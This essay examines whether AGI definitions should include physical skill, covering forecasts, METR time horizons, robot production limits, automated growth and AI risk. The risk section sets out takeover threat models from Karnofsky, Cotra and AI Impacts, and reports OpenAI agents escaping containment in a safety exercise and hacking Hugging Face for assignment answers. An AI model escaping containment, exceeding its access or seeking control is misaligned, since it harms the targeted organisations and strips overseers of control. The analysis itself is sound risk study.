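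Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will meet a cognitive-only definition by 2035, and a 30% chance that it will have the required physical skill by then. If the two are independent, so that news about one wouldn't change her estimate of the other, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. The chance of both can't exceed the 30% chance of physical skill alone, and it reaches 30% only if AI that has the physical skill by 2035 is certain to meet the cognitive definition by then too.

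The chance could also be below 18%, for example if companies paid for robotics by cutting research on general models. But general models now help control robots and write their software, so progress in either probably helps the other.

Where the forecaster ends up in this range depends on whether she thinks cognitive AGI would solve robotics.

| View | Chance of physical skill by 2035 if cognitive AGI arrives | Chance if it doesn't | Chance of physical skill overall | Chance of both |
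|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two are unrelated | 30% | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| Skilled robots need cognitive AGI, but may not follow in time | 50% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Cognitive AGI would nearly always solve robotics in time | 90% | 10% | 58% | 54% |

In the last row, the forecaster has to raise her estimate for physical skill from 30% to at least 54% if she accepts Binder's case that AGI could soon operate robots. Anyone who gives 60% for cognitive AGI and 30% for physical skill has already rejected the strong form of his argument, because those figures imply at most a 50% chance of skilled robots even if cognitive AGI arrives.

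The deadline matters too. If robots took three years to follow whenever cognitive AGI came first, the chance of both by 2035 would be the chance of cognitive AGI by 2032, plus the chance of robots getting there first. The chance is lower still if a single system has to do everything.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has one question about a "general" AI system, which has to assemble a model car, and another about a "weakly general" system, which has no physical task. The difference between their forecast dates looks like a direct estimate of how much time robotics adds.

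| When people forecast | Median for weakly general | Median for general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About March 2025 | October 2026 | Not compared | Not compared |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

Neither Metaculus question had resolved at the time of the latest forecasts. Forecasters put the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029 for the weakly general system, and between March 2028 and October 2036 for the general one.

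Robotics can't explain the whole gap, because the questions also differ in almost all their other requirements. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a system to pass a text-only Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well in the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The general question requires a harder Turing test, broader exams and programming problems, as well as the car.

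Each added requirement also lowers the chance of meeting them all. If a system had an 80% chance of meeting each of four requirements by some year, and these were independent, its chance of meeting all four would be 41%. Replacing three easy requirements with three harder ones could therefore delay the median forecast by years, even if none of them involved robotics.

Other differences between the two questions make the gap between their forecast dates too small. The weakly general question requires that the system had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, a condition that a model trained on much of the internet has probably broken. The question also refers to the Loebner Prize, which no longer runs. A system could easily have the necessary abilities and still not satisfy the question, in which case the question's date is too late as a forecast of when those abilities will arrive.

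Between June and the later forecasts, the median for the general system moved earlier by 27 months, compared with less than 10 months for the weakly general one. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, but the medians alone aren't enough to confirm it. The weakly general median had moved later by 20 months between March 2025 and June 2026, before coming partway back. A three-year gap isn't very large compared with shifts of that size.

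Another Metaculus question has a median forecast of 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, superintelligence would arrive around January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the general system, which must be able to assemble a model Ferrari. Medians don't strictly add up this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the general one. But anyone who accepts both dates has to explain why a superintelligent AI would need another ten months before it could assemble the car.

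Manifold's copy of the general question has shown an expected year of 2036, more than five years after the latest Metaculus median. Part of the gap arises because an expected year is an average, and a small chance of a very late date raises an average more than a median. The cleanest way to measure the effect of robotics would be to ask the same people two questions that differed only in whether they included the car task.

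### How much wording alone can do

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

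Both questions cover physical work, so robotics can't explain the 69 years between the answers. The answers should also be nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines could do every task of a plumber better and more cheaply than a plumber, it is hard to see what would be left of the occupation. Perhaps people who hear "every task" think of a list of separate skills, while people who hear "every occupation" think of a surgeon or a priest and doubt that a machine could replace them.

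A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the answers about "all tasks or occupations" in its suggested summary. Combining the individual forecasts by taking medians changed the overall result a lot, and AI Impacts had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

A newer survey explicitly excluded physical work from its definition of AGI and still produced a late date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming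 that happened, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction.

These dates assume that AGI will arrive, so they make it sound closer than the panel thought it was. If AGI has an 80% chance of ever arriving, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 given that it does, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is about 40%.

The Institute's cognitive-only definition gave 2050, and the Metaculus definition, which includes a physical test, gave 2030. Other differences must explain the 20-year gap, since adding the model car test could not make AGI arrive sooner. The Institute's definition is much stricter in other ways, because a system that failed in a single profession would not meet it, and the Metaculus forecasts are more recent and came from different people.

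The later date also deserves some scepticism. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In the Institute's own survey, for example, the panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of three to three and a half hours with 80% reliability. A model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

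### What time horizons measure

That three-hour figure is a time horizon, the measure people now use most often to extrapolate AI progress. METR, which devised it, pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

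A time horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and it won't succeed half the time on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

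*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

The speed of the trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is less clear that each doubling is an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs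 steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

For cognitive work, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They base the update on METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

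Others doubt that the horizons apply even to desk work outside the tests. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), extrapolations of METR's measure give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI sees in its internal work at 80% reliability, and 41 times those Google sees. METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

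### Why the trend can't date physical AGI

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. None requires a model to handle physical objects, so a trend in the results can't directly indicate when a robot will be able to install a bathroom.

A trend might still help forecast robotics if robotics followed the same curve with a lag. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for such curves in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The data were noisy but together suggested similar trends, though at very different levels. In an early version of the comparison, the time horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter than those for most other domains.

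At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a field that is 100 times behind is two years behind, and one that is 1,000 times behind is three. Physical AGI would follow cognitive AGI closely if robots' ability to handle objects were behind by a similar factor and improving at the same rate, but nobody has measured the gap or shown that the rate is the same. The closest of METR's domains to robotics is self-driving, a navigation task, and navigation is much easier for robots than handling objects.

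The time a person needs is a reasonable guide to how hard a software task is for AI, since longer tasks have more steps and more places to go wrong, but it is a poor guide for manual work. Catching a thrown egg takes a person a second and hammering in a nail takes ten, yet as of September no robot was known to have done Holson's versions of either. Robots already deliver food on journeys that take a person half an hour. A robot's "time horizon" would therefore depend mainly on which tasks the testers picked.

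Forecasters could use the time-horizon trend to date physical AGI indirectly, through robotics research. If AI can do all the desk work of a robotics laboratory by some year, skilled robots should follow after a delay for practice, testing and hardware. Time horizons give some evidence about that year but none about the delay, which is the point in dispute over Binder's argument.

### From one good robot to millions

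A single robot can satisfy an embodied definition of AGI. Replacing much physical labour would take millions, and somebody has to build them.

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated for Epoch AI, in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, that manufacturers had made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend because it starts from a small base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms that year and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

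They mainly asked which parts would run out first. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but high-precision reducers are not. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that converts fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. The humanoid in their calculations needs six reducers of a type called planetary. The world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids even if nobody else bought any. The supply of a second type sets the same limit. Robots with more complicated hands could need three times as many reducers.

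Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand jumps at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual work. Building capacity would take much of 2028. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although refitting a car plant is quicker.

| Humanoids per year by the end of 2030 | Their judgement |
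|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer production grows aggressively and factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

Wartime production suggests somewhat higher figures, 10 to 30 million. American tank output, for instance, grew 2.6-fold a year before the Second World War shock and 4.5-fold a year after it. But governments at war can order car factories to make tanks, and even with that power the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

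Three million robots would be a small workforce compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If each robot worked 20 hours a day at human speed, together they would do the work of 7.5 million people on eight-hour shifts. At a quarter of human speed, which is closer to what robots manage now, they would do the work of fewer than 2 million. A forecaster who correctly predicted the year of the first physically competent AGI could therefore still date its economic effects most of a decade too early if she assumed they would begin at once.

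These estimates assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, and AI that directs the work better than people could. They expect robot-built robots to matter, but only once many capable robots are in use.

### How fast an automated economy could double

Binder considers what happens once robots build robots. He uses US input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another. The entry for aluminium, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into making it. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds. From the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if machines did all the work and nearly all output went into expanding the system.

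Binder finds that such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Even with the time needed to build factories included, doubling would take well under two years. Making robots and their computer chips ten times as expensive barely changes the result, because they are a small part of the total cost.

Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because there is no point in building factories that nobody can staff. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Binder argues that if workers could be manufactured like any other product, reinvesting much more would be profitable.

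The calculation assumes no new technology and production methods that stay as they were in America in 2017. This probably makes the estimated growth too slow, because those methods suit human workers. It also assumes that the economy makes machinery, materials and energy, with little for anyone to consume. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Giving up fossil fuels would by itself bring the doubling time closer to two years at today's costs, and with both changes doubling would take longer still.

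Binder modelled the transition after AGI's arrival separately. In that model, total production takes several years to double for the first time, rather than doubling yearly from the outset, because the automated part of the economy starts from almost nothing. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production in the model reaches tens of millions a year within a few years, well above what Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, though Binder counts every kind of robot and they count only humanoids.

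Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar starting speed by cruder methods. US manufacturing holds about twice as much physical capital as the value it adds in a year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and they think good AI management could cut this to a year or less. They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but they lengthen this to between one and two years to account for building the factories, then shorten it again because AI would replace the engineers. Their estimate is loose: they give "on the order of a year" in the main text of their Forethought paper and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

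They divide the expansion into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully automated robot factories, and nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things because small objects are quicker to make. Growth speeds up as robots get cheaper. Based on experience in other industries, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

Suppose the time robots take to double in number halves after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take 18 months in total, the three after that nine months, and any number of doublings would fit within six years. Since the number of robots can't become infinite, the formula must be missing a limit on growth. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.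 But making robots requires heavy industry such as steelworks, which animals don't need to reproduce, and the later stages are much more speculative than the first doubling.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

The input-output tables may not show bottlenecks, because they record machinery in dollars by industry, and output of one product in an industry can be far harder to expand than output of the rest. Data on machine-part spending alone would not have shown that planetary reducers limit humanoid production. Manufacturers can build more reducer factories, so a shortage of this kind slows growth in the early years more than it lowers the eventual growth rate, but most forecasts are about the early years.

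Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that any worker can do the remaining task. If it were the repair of complicated machinery in cramped spaces, and only a fifth of workers could learn it, output could grow only fourfold. An economy doubling every year would reach that limit in two years, and further growth would then require better robots or more trained people.

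People may also choose to consume more and reinvest less. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to keep reinvestment high, and an economy that reinvests half its output still grows extremely fast. But four-fifths of output now goes to consumption, and a government whose voters have just lost their jobs would be under pressure to build houses and hospitals before more robot factories.

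Regulation is harder to assess. Binder thinks that some country would always allow the robots, because the profits would be enormous and the robots could build almost anywhere. That may be true of factories in general, but few places can make the most advanced chips, and the governments of those places could slow everyone else down. Local rules could also matter, since an automated mine or power station needs land and a grid connection, and neighbours can object to construction by robots as easily as to any other construction.

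The median Metaculus forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, which would double the economy in about ten years rather than every year. Only 35 people had answered, and economic growth differs from growth in physical output, because prices would collapse for whatever robots made in bulk. Still, 7.4% would be extraordinary by historical standards, and it is close to what Barnett's cautious case implies if AI does all the remote work over a decade and people keep doing the rest.

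## How leaving out robotics changes risk assessment

Some dangers from AI don't depend on robots, while others require large numbers of them. Someone who waits for AGI before taking precautions could therefore be early for one danger or much too late for another, depending on whether their definition of AGI includes physical competence.

| Risk | Physical work it involves | Who or what does that work |
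|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Running the computers and networks | People, in their ordinary jobs |
| Mass persuasion | Whatever the audience then does | The audience |
| Faster AI research | Making chips and maintaining data centres | People, in their ordinary jobs |
| Biological misuse | Laboratory work | A person who intends harm |
| Replacing workers and soldiers | Most of what those people do now | Robots in large numbers |
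| AI that no longer needs people | Mining, power supply, chipmaking and repairs | Robots or other machines in large numbers |

An AI system needs no physical skill to carry out a cyberattack, because the target is already on a network. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. A cyberattack can also do physical damage if the network controls something like a pump or a power station.

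An AI can also persuade people through screens. A system that changed how millions of people vote, or whom they hate, would have large physical effects without moving anything itself. AI research doesn't require robots either, and faster research could bring the other risks forward, since an AI that helps build better AI may also help build systems that are better at hacking and at controlling robots.

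Biological misuse requires physical lab work, but a person can do that work. An inability to handle lab equipment would therefore not make an AI that gave dangerous advice any safer. How much the advice helped would depend on whether the person lacked knowledge or hands-on skill.

The last two risks depend on how many robots there are and what people let them do. One robot that could do everything a soldier does would meet a demanding embodied definition of AGI, but it would not replace an army.

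### Whether waiting for robots would be too late

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI without bodies could defeat humanity. He imagines a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, which is close to the usual cognitive-only standard. He doesn't assume that the system is any cleverer than people.

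He starts by supposing that training the first such system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, which is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The inputs are rough, but if each copy took ten times as much computing power, there would still be enough to run 30 million copies.

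Karnofsky then asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry, because they could make money, recruit allies on Earth and operate machines remotely. He assumes that the AIs would want to do the same and would work together, and leaves why they might to other essays.

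People could respond by switching off the computers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he doubts that it would stop 300 million of them. That claim is the weakest part of his case, because he supports it with imagined scenarios. The number of copies doesn't settle the matter either, because copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots and all of them would be competing for the same limited supply of human labor.

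Still, even a serious chance that he is right matters for the choice of definition, because a warning tied to physical skill could come too late. Suppose AI met an embodied definition three years after a cognitive-only one. At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons would become about a thousand times longer in those three years. The trend may well slow, but even five doublings would make them 32 times longer.

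Karnofsky also expects people to see some warning signs, but he doesn't think this guarantees that they could act in time. He compares the situation to civil wars, in which people can go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success.

The same reasoning counts against using a cognitive-only definition of AGI to decide when AI has become dangerous. A system can be excellent at hacking and still fail at half the tasks in an ordinary office. The attack on Hugging Face happened before Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and people could see that the agents had done something dangerous without settling whether they were generally intelligent. For cyberattacks, it makes more sense to test for hacking ability than to wait for AGI under either definition.

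### What a system without a body still needs

The opposing argument is that AI depends on people for its survival, which limits what it could gain by turning on them. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed all humans today would probably be committing suicide. Data centres need electricity, and people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. The processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers in a few places.

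An AI might work out how to do all this itself, but its future would then depend on skills it had never tried. It could practise first, but AI Impacts points out that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It could also try to keep people working, but it would have to persuade or force specialists spread across many countries.

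The argument depends on the AI caring about the distant future. If it doesn't, the prospect of running out of chips won't deter it, though it also has less reason to seek power. AI Impacts accepts that murder-suicide would remain possible, as it is among people.

One reader objected that the post overstates the difficulties because it ignores obvious ways to reduce them. For example, suppose an AI needed only a tenth of the world's processors at a time and could store the rest without them ageing. If each processor lasted six years in use, the supply would last 60. But the AI would still need electricity, and the power stations would probably break down long before the processors ran out. A stockpile would give the AI more time to learn the missing skills, but it wouldn't make the AI independent.

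In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a milestone based on this dependence. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. The population includes its chips, power supply, factories and robots. It would have to maintain and replace all of these to survive, and it could grow only by mining quartz, refining it into silicon wafers, making chips from them, and building more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods it would also need new technology as old sources of energy and materials ran short.

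Cotra's milestone differs from both kinds of AGI because it depends on what people have actually built. An AI that could run a power station with robots isn't self-sufficient if human engineers still run the station. Self-sufficiency also doesn't require every human skill. The machines would need to repair lithography tools, for example, but not bathe frail patients. An AI could therefore reach this milestone and still fail a broad embodied test. It could also pass that test while people still ran the factories that made its chips.

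Cotra agrees with AI Impacts that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would not survive either. However, she thinks AI could plausibly take control of the world while people still did essential physical work, much as a government can rule farmers it depends on completely. She would therefore not delay safety measures until AIs were self-sufficient.

An AI might not need to force people to do physical work for it. The Live Science opinion piece *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* points out that huge numbers of people already work on building data centres, making chips and expanding the power supply for AI. This weakens the dependence argument against a gradual loss of control, since an AI can benefit from labour that people willingly sell. But these workers can also stop, and a government that wanted to halt AI could order them to.

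The dependence argument is therefore strong against the idea that AI without robots would suddenly kill everyone and carry on alone. It is much weaker against a takeover that leaves people working, and it barely applies to cyberattacks or to people misusing AI.

### How many people AI needs

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%. Cotra and Lee explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*.

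Lee's main reason is that machines have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair as well as capable. He once visited a company whose delivery robots worked well and seemed about to become common, but six years later they still weren't. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable ones. Cotra thinks controllers limit robots more than their bodies do, so she expects better AI to make existing designs far more useful. She also thinks very capable AI might develop tiny self-copying machines based more on biology than on robotics.

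Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten know-how. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating chip production is so profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

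AI's dependence on people is a matter of degree, which one could measure by counting the people required to sustain it. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems require tens of millions. She thinks it plausible that a few thousand people, working alongside millions of robots, could one day be enough. Lee doubts this because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a robot at a Chilean mine can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1%.

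The number of people an AI relies on matters for risk because it affects how easily they could refuse to cooperate. An AI that relied on 30 million workers would need the cooperation of whole countries, but one that relied on 1,000 might manage with a small group of willing or frightened people. Cotra would like researchers to map the work behind AI, from mines to data centres, and track how many people it takes. AGI definitions don't provide that number, whether or not they include physical skills, and specialised machines could greatly reduce it before any single robot was good at everything.

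### What laws and safety rules count

Most official texts about advanced AI leave out physical skill. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system with no physical skill could meet that description. The signatories want a prohibition on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the passage calling for this prohibition.

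The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence in two ways. It covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier outline by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, referred to "human cognitive performance and capabilities", which left unclear whether the capabilities had to be cognitive too.

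The second definition raises the dispute between Karnofsky and AI Impacts again. An AI without a body could plan humanity's disempowerment, but it could carry out the plan only if it could achieve enough through people and existing machines. The bill's sponsors don't need to settle this, because a system has to meet only one of the definitions.

The bill would also ban any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes one of them, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and notes that hacking is another. Neither requires a body. Reason objects that the sponsors have described current models as already able to do both, so the ban would outlaw systems in use today because of what later ones might do. Lowering the threshold to catch dangerous systems earlier also bans more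 harmless or useful ones.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in Congress. Sanders does address robots elsewhere. When he proposed a halt to new AI data centres in March, he described "AI and robotics" together as a technological revolution, as quoted in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

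California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its list of catastrophic risks includes expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes its developer's control, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. It also includes unsupervised conduct that would amount to "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it. A robot could commit an assault, so the law covers physical harm, but it applies whether or not a model has physical abilities. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But developers must also report a loss of control that kills or injures even one person.

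The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, the figure the Sanders bill also uses for its pause on advanced AI. Physical tasks could count towards generality, but the Act doesn't require any. Thresholds based on computing power are likely to cover large language models well before models that control robots, which are usually much smaller.

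The safety frameworks of three leading laboratories also set no threshold for skill with a robot. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's had thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research, and Google DeepMind's covered all of these areas as well as harmful manipulation.

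These rules name particular capabilities or amounts of computing power, so they mostly avoid the problem of defining AGI. They suit the risks in the first four rows of the table, where a system without a body can do the most harm. They are less suited to harm a model does when someone connects it to a machine.

### Injuries, robots and weapons

A robot can hurt people long before it is generally competent. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes. To make only one mistake a day, it would have to be 99.99% reliable. At that rate, the roughly 82,000 humanoids forecast to ship in 2026 would together make about 82,000 mistakes a day.

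Most of those mistakes would be trivial, such as dropping a spoon. The danger depends on the robot's body and surroundings as well as its error rate. A light, slow arm may do no harm when it misses a cup by ten centimetres, but an excavator that misses its target by the same distance could kill someone. Assessors who examine only the model can't distinguish these cases.

Adding physical tasks to the definition of AGI would not fix this, because injuries often come from what a system can't do reliably, and the definition covers only its abilities. For example, a robot that failed the coffee test by spilling boiling water would be more dangerous in a kitchen than one that passed. Safety inspectors therefore need to test robots that fall far short of AGI, in the places where people will use them.

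Rachman and colleagues open with an imagined care home in 2036, where a resident asks a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". The robot has to know that water that feels pleasant to one person can scald a frail one, and a written test could check this. It also has to control the tap, notice if the temperature changes and help the resident without letting them fall. A language model might fail at these physical tasks even if it answers every written question about bathing correctly.

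This gap matters more now that companies connect general models to robots. GPT-6 Astra's high scores in mathematics and office software would not have predicted the unsafe movements that cut short its trials on real robots. Time pressure is another difficulty, because a robot holding somebody up can't always pause for ten seconds, a delay that would only annoy a chatbot's user.

A fair safety test would give the model a particular robot and a set of ordinary and awkward requests, then count dangerous movements as well as finished tasks. It would include cases where the model should refuse or call a person. The results would apply only to that combination of model and robot, so testers would have to repeat the test when either changed.

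A cognitive-only assessment can also overlook automated weapons. Flying a drone to a target mainly takes navigation, which robots already do much better than handling objects, so an AI could use force without having much manual skill. An embodied definition that required manual skill could therefore miss the danger too. It is more useful to ask which weapons an AI can operate, how many there are, and whether a person decides when to fire.

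Karnofsky expects companies and armed forces to connect AI to large numbers of robots and weapons because it will be useful. If he is right, the risk from a model could rise steeply even if the model didn't change. Evaluators would miss this increase unless they repeated their pre-release safety evaluation as the model was connected to more robots and weapons.

### States that need fewer people

Large numbers of robots could also change who holds power. Binder argues that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep governments accountable. A ruler who loses the support of the people who fund and defend the state risks losing power. If machines did the work and the fighting, the ruler could ignore those people.

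Binder writes that "full automation could make every state a petrostate." Rulers with oil money depend less on taxing their people and often pay less attention to them. He also mentions horses, which people stopped keeping for farm work and cavalry once engines could do both.

The change could also affect relations between countries. A small country with an automated industrial base could produce more weapons than a much larger one without one. In an economy that doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the output. Forethought warns that a country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military and economic advantage. It adds that AI itself could overthrow humanity sooner if robots were built up faster, since many routes to a takeover involve new physical infrastructure.

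Binder's argument about citizens is plausible, but the comparisons overstate it. Unlike horses, citizens have votes, courts and trade unions. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its taxpayers. Many democracies also have small volunteer armies, and retired people have plenty of political influence although few of them work or fight. Accountability seems to depend partly on habits and laws that would not vanish when robots arrived, but might erode over a generation if nobody in power had a practical reason to keep them. Binder doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and points out that the same machines could build houses and hospitals.

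A cognitive-only definition would capture part of this change. If AI took over desk work, a state could lose office workers' income tax and come to rely on taxing a few AI companies. It would also need fewer human officials, but it would still need people to drive lorries, repair power lines, police the streets and fight, and those people could strike or refuse orders. Their refusal might even matter more than before, because the state could replace everyone else.

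A definition has to include enough physical work to cover what soldiers and essential workers do if it is to account for the loss of that last form of leverage. The coffee test and the model car are too narrow. Nilsson's employment test comes closest because it includes manual jobs, but it measures what machines can do, and a government depends on its people until it has enough machines and has put them to work.
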